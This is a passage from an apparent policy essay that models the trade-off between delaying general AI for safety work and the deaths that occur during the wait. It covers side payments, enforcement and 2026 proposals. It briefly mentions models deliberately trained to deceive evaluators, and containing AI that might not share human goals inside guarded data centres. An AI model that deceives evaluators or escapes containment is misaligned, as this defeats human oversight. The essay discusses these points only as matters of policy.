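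Those customers include hospitals and drug researchers, so present people would lose services instead of time. A package that also offered clinics cheap access to existing AI would need some of the same computing power.

Taking computing power from capability research delays launch. In Gan's main case, each percentage point moved to safety delays it by a little over three days, and halving capability research delays it by about four months. Roughly half a million people die worldwide in three days. The delay also gives researchers more time to learn before each new stage, so each unit of safety work done with this computing power removes about 25 per cent more danger.

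Whether computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research depends on the company. Gan finds that it should usually come from customers, if they could use the computing power freed when development ends. But when capability research uses more than about 64 per cent of the total, it is better to take it from there. By his reading of Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers. At a company like that, the better way to do more safety research would delay general AI a little.

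Skilled staff are scarce too. Someone who knows how to train a large model can work on safety or on capabilities, and training newcomers takes years. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a new alignment team, to be spent over four years. It dissolved the team within a year, and one of the team's leaders said they had been "struggling for compute". A promise of extra safety work means little if a company can withdraw it whenever a product needs the same chips and people.

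Safety research can also make AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed that they could train a system by asking people which of two results they preferred. The method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT, whose success sped up the race between companies. Present people might welcome an earlier launch, but longtermists would have paid to speed it up. In Gan's model, this side effect barely reduces the benefit of a safety floor when customers supply the computing power. If a fifth of the computing power given to safety also advances capabilities, the floor lowers the risk by 28 points instead of 29.

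Some safety work has to wait for the finished system, which is why Bostrom favours a short pause just before deployment. Earlier work can make that pause more productive but can't replace it. Evaluations and security can also take time, because testers may hold up a release and strict access rules slow a company's own researchers.

Early work helps more if it carries over to later models. In Gan's scenario, if half of what researchers learn stops applying as models get stronger, a safety floor lowers the risk by 21 points instead of 29. The best time for a pause can also change. If half of early knowledge is lost and research on the strongest models is three times as productive, a twelve-month pause works best about nine months in, where it lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start. If all early knowledge carries over, pausing at the start is best and lowers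 the risk by 60 points.

Funders could test now whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next. The results would show both sides how much early safety work can shorten the delay, and the testing wouldn't hold anything up.

Whether safety spending delays AI also depends on where the money comes from. Jones raised the idea of taxing GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and spending the revenue on safety. Like the data-centre taxes discussed earlier, this would probably slow AI somewhat. Funding safety from general taxation would not slow AI, but voters would notice the cost more.

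### Could effort take the place of delay?

In an online debate about slowing down AI, participants discussed the rule that people who care only about those alive today should accept a year of delay only if it removes more than one percentage point of risk. One participant, who was very worried about AI, thought that even this rule would justify investing massively in safety. He argued that some measures could cut the risk substantially through sheer effort, without delaying powerful AI much. But he saw only about a 7 per cent chance that the world would come near the effort the rule calls for.

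A critic thought the rule was reckless, because anyone who applied it every year could end up accepting a 1 per cent risk of extinction each time, or about 63 per cent over a century. The critic also thought it much more likely than not that launching superintelligence would kill everyone. The first participant replied that people would face this gamble only once, because after AI they would have few such choices left to make. He added that the danger would stay above 50 per cent only if the one realistic way to lower it were to wait more than 30 years, which many people who worry about AI don't believe.

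The disagreement is largely about φ, the share of the risk that money can remove on a fixed schedule. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. For them φ is close to zero, meaning that a larger safety budget on today's timetable would barely reduce the risk. Gan's scenario falls in between, with safety work removing a good part of a very large risk without delay but still leaving a large one.

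The participant who argued for massive effort didn't think it was enough either, and also favoured waiting about ten years before building AI far beyond human ability. In the meantime, people would use tightly controlled AI systems at or slightly below the level of top experts, partly to prevent some of the deaths the delay would otherwise cause.

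## Does a package beat the best single pace?

Suppose longtermists and present people could negotiate only over the launch date. In the example used most often so far, the launch risk is 20 per cent today, safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, and present people die at Bostrom's rate of 2.5 per cent a year. Present people do best with a launch in about eight months.

Longtermists also have a best date, if they want the highest chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. Safety work keeps lowering the launch risk, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity in the meantime. If b is the yearly chance of such a disaster, humanity's chance of survival with a launch after t years is

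S(t) = e^(−b·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))

This is highest when the launch risk has fallen to b/(b + r). After that, another year of waiting adds more danger than it removes. With b at 0.1 per cent, longtermists would launch once the risk reached 0.94 per cent, after about 29 years.

Nobody has measured b. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. That leaves a little under 0.1 per cent a year for everything else. If b were 1 per cent, longtermists would want to launch after about eight years, and much of the disagreement would disappear. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the same two dangers and was surprised how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

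### Haggling over a date alone

The table shows what each side gets from a launch date with no concessions.

| Wait before launch | Expected life of present people | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,120 years | 80.0% |
| 8 months | 1,121 years | 81.3% |
| 5 years | 1,094 years | 87.8% |
| 10 years | 1,023 years | 92.1% |
| 20 years | 844 years | 95.6% |
| 29 years | 692 years | 96.2% |

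Between eight months and 29 years, a longer delay helps longtermists and hurts people alive today. Outside that range, the two sides agree on whether a longer delay is better. If the law banned general AI for 50 years, for example, both would gain by shortening the ban to 29 years.

The gains from a deal on the date therefore depend on what happens without one. If the alternative is a launch today, present people are no worse off with any wait of up to about 16 months, which raises humanity's chance of survival from 80 to as much as 82.6 per cent. Longtermists who want a larger increase need a longer wait, but present people have no reason to agree to one because it would leave them worse off.

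### Adding something else to the deal

Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes a customer and a supplier who settle the price of a product before discussing anything else. They can then no longer trade a small change in price for a large gain on delivery or contract length. In such trades, which negotiators call logrolling, each side gives way on the issue that matters less to it and gets its way on the one that matters more.

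Legislators do this too. Mansbridge and Martin (2013), in *Negotiating Agreement in Politics*, describe how a bipartisan group of US senators negotiated an immigration bill in private that year. The senators cared about different parts of the reform, so each backed the others' priorities on the condition that the others backed the whole bill. The Senate passed it, but the House never voted on it.

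Mansbridge and Martin also report that up to 60 per cent of participants in a negotiation can miss possible joint gains because of fixed-pie bias, the assumption that whatever one side wins the other must lose. People who argue only about whether to pause AI make the same assumption, which is mostly correct as long as the date is the only issue.

The parties can negotiate which issues to include. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, first printed in 1983, Sebenius (2009) pointed out that adding an issue can create a range of deals acceptable to both sides where none existed before. It can also shrink that range, or give the stronger side a new way to use its power.

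The simplest addition to a later launch is a side payment to people alive today, such as better medicine or a chance of revival. It works only if they value it more than what they lose by waiting, and if longtermists give up less to provide it than the extra safety is worth to them.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) applied the idea to people with different moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to the world's poorest people. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for a larger gain by their own moral standards, and neither has to change the other's mind.

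Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He includes cases where only one side gains morally, as when someone pays others to become vegetarians. A bargain over AI would usually be of this kind, because longtermists would be seeking a better future, while many people alive today would be accepting longer or more comfortable lives for themselves.

Some of the gains would instead come from disagreement about the launch risk. Ord notes that differences of belief also make trade possible, as on the stock market.

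Ord assesses a deal by comparing every available option under both moral views. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. A voluntary trade must also leave both sides better off than they would be without it. When no option does this, he suggests a lottery or a side payment.

A compromise launch date is better than a gamble between two extremes. A coin toss between waiting eight months and waiting 29 years would give present people about 907 expected years and humanity an 88.8 per cent chance of survival. A fixed wait of six years offers the same chance of survival and about 1,082 expected years. Only a side payment can improve on the compromise.

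### A ten-year package against a five-year wait

Suppose the two sides would otherwise compromise on a five-year delay. Neither Bostrom nor Ord has made the following comparison, and its figures are only illustrative.

Waiting ten years instead of five raises the chance of survival from 87.8 to 92.1 per cent, but the average person alive today loses 71 expected years. Longtermists could make up for that loss by paying for medical care that lowers the death rate throughout the wait. If the care cuts the death rate by a fraction c, m0 in the timing formula becomes m0·(1 − c). A cut of 27 per cent brings the average person back to 1,094 expected years, the same as with a five-year delay. With any larger cut, both sides do better than under that delay.

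Preservation could also make the package better than the best single pace. Under the timing formula with revival, this happens once s, the share of the dying who are later revived, exceeds about 25 per cent.

No single date matches either package. A survival chance of 92.1 per cent requires a ten-year wait, which leaves present people with 1,023 expected years if they get nothing else. They can have 1,094 only if the launch comes within five years. A package with a cut slightly above 27 per cent therefore beats every date from five to ten years on both survival and present people's expected years. Present people would still prefer a launch in eight months. To leave them as well off as on their favourite date, the cut would have to be about 37 per cent.

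Even 27 per cent would be hard for medicine to achieve. If the improvement built up steadily from the first day, death rates would have to fall about 6.4 per cent a year faster than they otherwise would, whereas they have lately been falling by about 1.5 per cent a year in western Europe. An s of 25 per cent is even further from current practice, since fewer than one in a million dying people now choose preservation. The package beats the best single pace in theory, but the evidence on delivery suggests it would not reach whole populations within ten years.

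The required cut also depends on what present people believe and value.

| Change to the example | Cut in death rates that makes ten years as good as five |
|---|---|
| No change | 27% |
| People discount future years by 3% | 19% |
| They also expect life to be twice as good after launch | 52% |
| Launch risk is 5% today | 44% |
| Launch risk is 50% today | None needed |
| Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 44% |

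How large the concession must be depends on the recipients' beliefs. A longtermist who puts the launch risk at 50 per cent may feel that she owes present people nothing, but a recipient who puts it at 5 per cent will still refuse anything less than a 44 per cent cut.

With Barnett's lower count of deaths, a ten-year delay gives the average person about 1,204 expected years and a five-year delay about 1,187, so no concession is needed for the extra five years. The conflict starts with longer delays. Moving from ten years to twenty would raise the chance of survival to 95.6 per cent, and cutting the yearly death rate by about 18 per cent would make up for the longer wait, assuming the rate is otherwise constant.

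One of Bostrom's calculations is a reason for caution. He supposed that, as soon as general AI was ready to deploy, mortality fell to the level he expects after a successful launch. That is a far bigger medical advance than any longtermist could promise, yet the best pause before deployment did not grow dramatically longer. In that version of his model, most safety gains come early in the pause, and a 3 per cent discount rate makes people impatient even when they are unlikely to die. With a 1.5 per cent rate, the best pause was longer, especially where the launch risk remained high. Better medicine therefore justifies a long delay only if safety work is still making progress years into it.

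### When would the package lose?

The comparison assumes that the better medicine arrives only if there is a deal. If drug companies would have produced it anyway, people alive today could have had it with a five-year delay, which would give them about 1,132 expected years. The ten-year package would then give them 38 fewer. Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust. In his example, Paul has to believe that Victoria wouldn't have given the money without the deal, and she may not be sure herself. The parties to a contract can check whether someone paid, but not what that person would have done otherwise.

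Longtermists have a similar worry, that the delay will be cut short. With a death rate 27 per cent lower, present people would prefer a delay of about 3.3 years, so they would do best to take the medicine and launch long before year ten. The medicine therefore has to be conditional on the delay.

Longtermists might also do better to spend the package's money on safety work. If that raised the share of risk removed each year from 10 to about 18 per cent, a five-year delay would give the same 92.1 per cent chance of survival, and present people would expect about 1,148 years instead of 1,094. A concession is worth buying only if the same money couldn't speed up safety work that much, which donors can only guess.

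Longtermists may end up worse off if they grant a concession that speeds up general AI. Suppose the parties agree on a ten-year delay, but a medical exemption spreads so many skills and chips that someone launches general AI after four years. Humanity's chance of survival is then 86.5 per cent, lower than with a five-year delay and no concessions. People alive today would be delighted with the early launch, because it gives them a life expectancy of about 1,135 years.

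Concessions cannot justify a delay that achieves nothing. If safety work removed only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, waiting ten years instead of five would raise the chance of survival from 80.6 to 81.1 per cent, and longtermists would have to cut deaths by 44 per cent in exchange for that half-point gain. If it removed less than about 0.4 per cent a year, even longtermists would prefer to launch at once, because the background danger would grow faster than the launch risk fell.

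Ord notes that moral trade could also tempt someone who doesn't care about animals to start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. An AI company could likewise announce a faster schedule so that longtermists would pay it to slow down. Ord doubted that this problem would make things worse overall, since people would stop making offers that did more harm than good. His reply is weaker for AI, because the company might be months from launch by the time longtermists noticed the pattern. Offers to the public carry less of this risk, since ordinary people can't threaten to build general AI.

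### How do the concessions combine?

The benefits of better medicine and preservation overlap because both protect people from the same deaths. If medicine prevents a woman's heart attack, she doesn't need to be revived, and if medicine fails, she loses less if she can be revived. The table gives expected years of life for the average person and for someone who would otherwise have about ten years to live.

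| Agreement | Average person | Ten years left to live |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, no concession | 1,094 | 753 |
| 10 years, no concession | 1,023 | 485 |
| 10 years, death rate 27% lower | 1,094 | 635 |
| 10 years, 25% of the dying revived | 1,095 | 691 |
| 10 years, both | 1,149 | 803 |

Under the ten-year delay, each concession alone gives the average person about 71 or 72 more years. The two together give 125 more rather than 143, because medicine has already kept alive some of the people who would otherwise have been revived. Even so, a mixture of smaller concessions may be easier to deliver. A 15 per cent cut in deaths together with an s of 13 per cent would also make a ten-year delay as good as a five-year one for the average person.

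The older person in the last column shows why longtermists might need to offer both medicine and preservation. Neither alone makes up for the five extra years, but together they do. That person would still be far better off with a launch today, which gives 1,120 expected years, so these concessions persuade only someone who expects at least a five-year delay anyway.

Faster safety work combines differently with other concessions because it shortens the delay that longtermists have to compensate present people for. If safety work removed 20 per cent of the risk a year instead of 10, humanity would reach a 92.1 per cent chance of survival after 4.4 years. Present people would expect about 1,164 years of life, only five fewer than on their own best date, so a small concession would be enough to make up the difference. The longtermists' best date would move from 29 years away to 17.

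Faster safety work would not make a ten-year delay much cheaper, however. Present people would lose about 93 expected years by waiting ten years rather than launching on their best date, against 98 with slower safety work. With faster safety work they could launch sooner at lower risk, so they would have more to give up by waiting. Longtermists would save much money only if they asked for a shorter delay in response. If they still insisted on ten years, they would have to pay almost as much as before.

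Wealth promised for after launch can work against the other concessions. In the earlier table, expecting life to be twice as good after launch raised the required cut in deaths from 19 to 52 per cent. A government that guaranteed everyone a share of AI's profits, whatever the launch date, would therefore need to offer a larger cut in deaths to make the delay acceptable. Cash paid during the wait has the opposite effect, and people who live longer because of better medicine also collect it for longer.

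### Does anyone have to be paid?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks separately proposed a test for policies that hurt some people and help others. A policy passes if the winners gain enough to compensate every loser and still be better off, whether or not they do. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. He thought economists could approve of the repeal and leave politicians to decide whether to compensate the landowners.

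A longtermist could claim that even a 29-year delay passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the future might contain so many people, living so well, that they could compensate everyone alive today many times over. But people who don't exist yet can't pay anyone, and on a person-affecting view their gains from existing don't count. Under such a delay, the average person alive today would lose about 430 expected years without being compensated.

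The test also gives unstable answers when lives are at stake, because the same delay can pass on one measure and fail on another. An economist could ask how much a sick man would pay to prevent the delay. He can't pay more than he owns or can borrow, so by this measure a poor man's life counts for less than a rich man's. Or the economist could ask how much the man would accept in return for the delay. If he expects it to kill him, no sum may be enough.

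Moral trade sets a stricter standard, because each party to Ord's trades must prefer the result to what would have happened otherwise. Compensation therefore has to reach the people who bear the loss, and the figures in favour of a ten-year package assume that it does. If the delay happens without the medicine, present people lose 71 expected years compared with the five-year compromise, and the arrangement is not a moral trade by this standard.

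### Is an average gain enough?

Even if longtermists pay for the whole package, it changes who bears the danger, which the average doesn't show. In Bostrom's model, about 12 of every 100 people alive today would die during a five-year wait. Under the package, with a ten-year wait and a death rate 27 per cent lower, about 17 would. The chance that the launch kills everyone still alive would fall from about 12 per cent to 7 per cent. The package therefore reduces a risk that everyone shares, but five more people in every 100 would die before a launch they would otherwise have lived to see.

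Defenders can say that nobody knows in advance who the five will be. If each of the 100 had the same chance of being among them, each could accept the package as a better bet, and anyone who later died would have lost a gamble that was fair when she took it. People buy insurance and have surgery on the same reasoning.

In reality, people know a good deal about their own chances. When the delay grows from five years to ten, a healthy 25-year-old gains about 65 expected years, even without a concession. Someone with ten years left loses 118 expected years, even with the medicine. An agreement that is fair behind a veil of ignorance may therefore look quite different to someone who already knows their prognosis.

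People who would live to year five but not to year ten lose the most from the longer delay. A patient who will die within six months has a strong claim to help, but she would miss the launch under either delay. A 78-year-old with moderate heart failure may lose centuries of expected life. If longtermists can't lower everyone's death rate by 27 per cent, they should spend first on people like him, paying for treatment that works within a few years and for preservation if the treatment fails.

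Some people will object that nobody may trade lives in this way, even if people gain on average. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls complained that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person. One person can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but when a society makes that trade, some people lose so that others can gain. On this view, 25-year-olds can't justify the heart patient's death by pointing to their own longer lives.

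Yet every launch date exposes someone to a risk of death for the sake of others. An immediate launch would give the heart patient his best chance and expose the 25-year-old to a 20 per cent risk that she could have reduced by waiting. Refusing to bargain still trades one person's risk against the other's, on terms that favour whoever would otherwise have decided the date.

Moral rules may still limit what the parties can offer. Ord notes that someone who believes certain acts are always wrong can take part in moral trade as long as the deal doesn't require such an act. Someone who thinks that blocking a cure by force is close to killing could therefore give up his own claim to an early launch in return for a concession, but not his neighbour's. Mansbridge and Martin warn that a political deal can serve the people negotiating it and harm people who have no representative there, such as non-voters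 and future generations. In a bargain over AI, longtermists would speak for future generations, and the people most likely to be unrepresented would be the very old, the very ill and the poor.

Drug regulation is the closest existing practice to delaying general AI. Regulators make companies test new drugs for years, and some patients die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. Most people accept this because untested drugs would kill others. Many countries make an exception for dying patients, who may try an unapproved drug at their own risk. Such a delay can't include that exception, because launching general AI early enough to save dying people would put everyone else at risk too.

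## Could anyone pay for such a bargain and make it hold?

Longtermist donors could pay for concessions, but neither they nor the people who would receive the concessions decide when general AI launches. AI companies set the date, within limits that governments could tighten. Paying the recipients would therefore delay general AI only if it also changed what a company or a government does.

### Who would sign?

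In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier, and that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are the two people who control whether it slows down. Neither the companies nor the two leaders need a longtermist foundation's money.

People alive today have no one to negotiate for them, and their interests differ. Bostrom points out that for the elderly and the gravely ill "the end is much closer", so a ten-year delay could harm them and help a healthy 25-year-old. Elected governments come closest to representing both groups, but most of the world's people can't vote in the country where the leading AI companies are based.

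Patients have sometimes bargained for themselves. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists protested against slow drug approval, and regulators eventually let some patients who couldn't join a trial take experimental drugs. The activists had leverage because researchers needed them as volunteers. People dying of old age have no such leverage over AI companies.

The bargain would therefore have to work indirectly, through three steps, all of which must succeed. Donors and governments would pay for better care, voters would tolerate a delay they might otherwise resent, and politicians would find it easier to restrain the companies.

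### What would it cost?

Assuming Bostrom's mortality rate, a ten-year delay would be as good for the average person as a five-year one if death rates fell by 27 per cent. About 62 million people die each year, so this would mean preventing about 17 million deaths a year. At $5,500 a life, the cost of saving one with malaria nets, that would come to about $92 billion a year. The true cost would be far higher, because malaria kills only about 600,000 people a year and most other deaths are much more expensive to prevent.

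Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder with longtermist sympathies. Between 2014 and then, it gave away over $4 billion, or a little under $0.4 billion a year, and much of that went to global health and farm animal welfare. The table lists its budget and some larger ones alongside concessions that would cost roughly the same.

| Dollars a year | Who spends about that much | What it could buy |
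|---|---|---|
| $0.1–0.2 billion | Outside funders of AI safety research | The morphine that dying patients in poor countries lack |
| $0.4 billion | Coefficient Giving, on average | Malaria nets that save about 73,000 lives |
| $48 billion | US National Institutes of Health | Preservation for 600,000 people, 1 per cent of those who die |
| $725 billion | The four largest AI builders, in planned capital spending for 2026 | $10,000 for every death, with about $100 billion left over |
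| $5 trillion | Half of all health spending worldwide | Preservation for everyone who dies, or $50 a month for everyone alive |

Longtermist donors can afford only the concessions in the top two rows. The National Institutes of Health already spend their budget on other research, so they could pay for a concession only if Congress gave them more money or they cut some of that research.

The owners of AI companies could become much richer donors. Anthropic counts roughly 20 per cent of its shares as committed to public benefit. If the company were worth $1 trillion, those shares would be worth $200 billion, enough for one year of the spending on ageing research that some writers want. But a long delay would lower the value of the shares.

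Donors can still pay for cheaper projects, such as the metformin trial, a hospital network for testing unpatented drugs, or a careful test of whether preserved brains keep memories. None of these would lower a population's death rate by 27 per cent within ten years.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Grant-makers use "additionality" to mean that a benefit wouldn't have come without the deal. Ord's problem of counterfactual trust is about this same condition. The metformin trial would meet it, but more money for AI drug discovery mostly would not.

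The treaty that protects the ozone layer offers a precedent. In 1990 rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help poorer ones give up the chemicals that were destroying it. China and India, which had refused to join without such help, then signed. The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning what a factory spends to switch to a safer chemical beyond what its owner would have spent anyway. Officials can estimate that sum from the factory's accounts, but no comparable records exist for the medical discoveries that would have happened without a deal to delay AI.

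As a cruder test, a country could promise to keep its health research budget at or above its average for the past three years, and count only spending above that average as a concession. US federal grants to states often carry similar rules, so that states don't replace their own money with federal money.

Longtermists need the same assurance about the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that in late 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nobody had paid for the postponement, so a donor who had offered a clinic in exchange for those six weeks would have bought no extra delay.

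### Who delivers first?

If donors pay for everything at the start, a company can still launch early. If the delay comes first, donors may lose interest once they have what they wanted. Breaking the exchange into small steps limits what either side can lose.

In the first half of 2014, under an interim nuclear agreement, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in instalments while inspectors checked that it was giving up its most highly enriched uranium. A fuller agreement followed in 2015, and the United States left it in 2018 although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its terms. The instalments helped the two sides begin, but they couldn't stop a later president from withdrawing.

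Donors could use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have met their terms. Suppose they gave a trustee $10 billion, and the trustee released $1 billion to hospitals and drug trials for each year in which inspectors found no forbidden training. Donors couldn't withdraw the money while the delay held. If a company launched general AI in year four, after three payments, the trustee would return the other $7 billion.

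The hospitals would then lose $7 billion because of something a company did. A company that expected to earn hundreds of billions from launching would be unlikely to hold back to protect hospital budgets, so the company itself would have to put down a very large deposit. With a $25 billion deposit and an 80 per cent chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be $20 billion, which would deter only a company that expected to gain less than that.

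Criminal penalties can go beyond fines. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would impose up to 20 years in prison on people who break its ban and a "corporate death penalty" on companies.

Some concessions can't be paid for one year at a time, because a six-year drug trial that loses its funding in year four may produce nothing useful. Donors should pay for those in full at the start, and choose projects they would be glad to have funded even if the delay collapsed. Treatment for high blood pressure and pain relief for the dying both meet that test and reach old people early.

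For new medicines, donors can instead pay on delivery. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumonia vaccines for poor countries, payable only when companies supplied doses. This left donors little risk of paying for failure, but patients could still have received nothing, so such a commitment is a weak promise to someone with five years to live.

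### When would the delay end?

Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause meant to be temporary could easily become indefinite. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years without a fixed end date. Germany took its oldest nuclear plants offline for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and closed its last nuclear plant in 2023. Other moratoriums did end, including the one biologists imposed on recombinant DNA research in 1974.

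He expected AI to follow the German example because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. A long pause would also become more frightening to lift, because chips and algorithms would improve in the meantime and capabilities might leap as soon as companies could train again. Governments that foresaw the leap would be tempted to extend the pause. He also thought an indefinite ban would probably need something close to a world government, since any country that broke it could become extremely rich.

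In the timing model, using Barnett's lower count of deaths, the average person in the 20 per cent case gains 84 expected years from a ten-year delay. A chance of about 7 per cent that the delay never ends would cancel that gain.

Under Bostrom's higher mortality rate, lowering the chance of an endless delay by about seven percentage points would be worth as much to the average person as cutting deaths by 27 per cent. A believable end date may therefore be the cheapest large concession longtermists can offer, since it needs no new medicine. They would give up nothing by offering it unless they wanted the delay to continue.

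Legislators can write a law that expires unless they renew it. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a law will end. Congress repeatedly renewed surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that were due to expire at the end of 2005.

A fixed end date also allows a launch on that day, however dangerous the system still is. A delay that ends only when developers reach safety milestones avoids this, but it could last for decades if nobody can meet them. One compromise would let the delay lapse after ten years unless a large majority of legislators voted for a two-year extension. Each extension would require a new concession, which would give longtermists a reason not to ask for one lightly.

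About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, so officials deciding whether to extend the delay would need to know whether another year would reduce the risk of launching AI by more than that. They can't measure the risk that finely and would have to judge it from tests, such as whether evaluators can catch models deliberately trained to deceive them. They might also misuse their discretion. One Astral Codex Ten reader asked what would stop whoever controls the limit from keeping AI scarce for profit.

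### What do the 2026 proposals offer?

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary of the bill gives no end date for the pause and includes no medical programme or share of AI's wealth. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though several AI company employees support it.

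In a December speech Sanders acknowledged AI's value in research and healthcare, and he plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He proposed the 50 per cent public stake in AI companies in a separate bill.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He writes that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", and that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He presents these cures as a reason to build AI rather than as compensation for waiting. His plan consists of independent evaluators inside each company and coordination both among companies in democratic countries and between governments.

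Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two". In the 20 per cent case, the average person would lose about two of 1,120 expected years to a two-year delay, even at Bostrom's mortality rate, so most people would need almost no concession. Someone with ten years left to live would lose about 158 expected years, and Amodei's three steps offer that person nothing. In a separate essay, he promised "substantial financial backing" for a plan to help people who lose their jobs to AI, but that would compensate them for AI's arrival, not its delay.

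By the end of November, Amodei had moved from principles to draft terms for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His five principles cover risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and limits on how fast frontier AI advances. None of them concerns medicine or shared wealth. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Diario TI reports that he would block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements, but it gives no values for the thresholds.

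Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from dangerous AI, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

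Plan A goes furthest towards a package of concessions. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed lead author Daniel Kokotajlo for a podcast, describe the plan's aim as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development, which would also leave time to distribute AI's benefits.

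Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how AI would fund the benefits. Developers would keep improving AI until the mid-2030s, then pause for roughly ten years at about the level of the best human experts. Millions or billions of copies would work on medicine, the economy and safety inside guarded data centres. The writer promises "cancer cures in 2035". Each citizen would receive a dividend worth $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

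This would solve the cost problem, but only by launching in the 2030s something that most people would call general AI, and delaying just the more dangerous stage. People alive today would get much of what they hope for from an early launch. Longtermists would have to trust guards, monitoring and locked data centres to contain AI that might not share human goals.

The money also depends on extraordinary growth. A dividend of $25,000 for every American would cost about $8.5 trillion, more than a quarter of current US output. The plan assumes that the economy grows at double-digit and then triple-digit percentage rates each year. If AI turned out to be useful but less revolutionary, limiting it would postpone modest benefits and there would be no dividend. The writer accepts that in that case he is "wrong about everything", but thinks the mistake wouldn't matter much.

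Plan A has an answer to Barnett's worry, because it gives several reasons to end the delay within a decade or two. Arms treaties tend to break down, and the American–Russian limits on nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Inspectors might find 98.5 per cent of the world's AI chips, but a country could secretly use the remaining 1.5 per cent to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than ten years. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually let small groups do the same.

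Countries other than the United States and China would get data centres, access to the AI and a share of its wealth. The writer calls this a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. Billions of people would therefore depend on American and Chinese generosity, and the two powers could withdraw these benefits without endangering the deal.

### What do people say they want?

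Polls show wide support for caution. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable.

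Sanders has cited newer figures. Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of his article for *The Atlantic*, reports that 91 per cent of Americans want safeguards on AI and 73 per cent fear it could threaten human survival. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* quotes him as saying that 81 per cent think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. He gives no sample size or question wording, so these figures show the public mood at best.

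Americans are also fairly open to AI in medicine. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, 66 per cent thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. But in an earlier Pew survey of 5,410 adults, only 44 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 84 per cent of AI experts. People who don't expect AI to cure them would see little loss in waiting for it.

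The answers suggest that many people would accept slower AI without compensation, but the pollsters didn't say how long the delay would last or how many people might die during it. Support for Sanders's wealth fund shows that people would like the money, but not that they would accept a delay in exchange for it. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample about a ten-year delay and the other half about the same delay with free treatment for heart disease.

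Some opponents of a slowdown want evidence more than payment. A second Astral Codex Ten reader, who doubts that superintelligence is near, promised to back international limits if AI pushed yearly economic growth above 10 per cent, put more than 20 per cent of workers out of a job, or posed a proven security threat far beyond recent ones. A law that took effect only after one of these things happened might win over people like him without paying them.

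### Profit and national power

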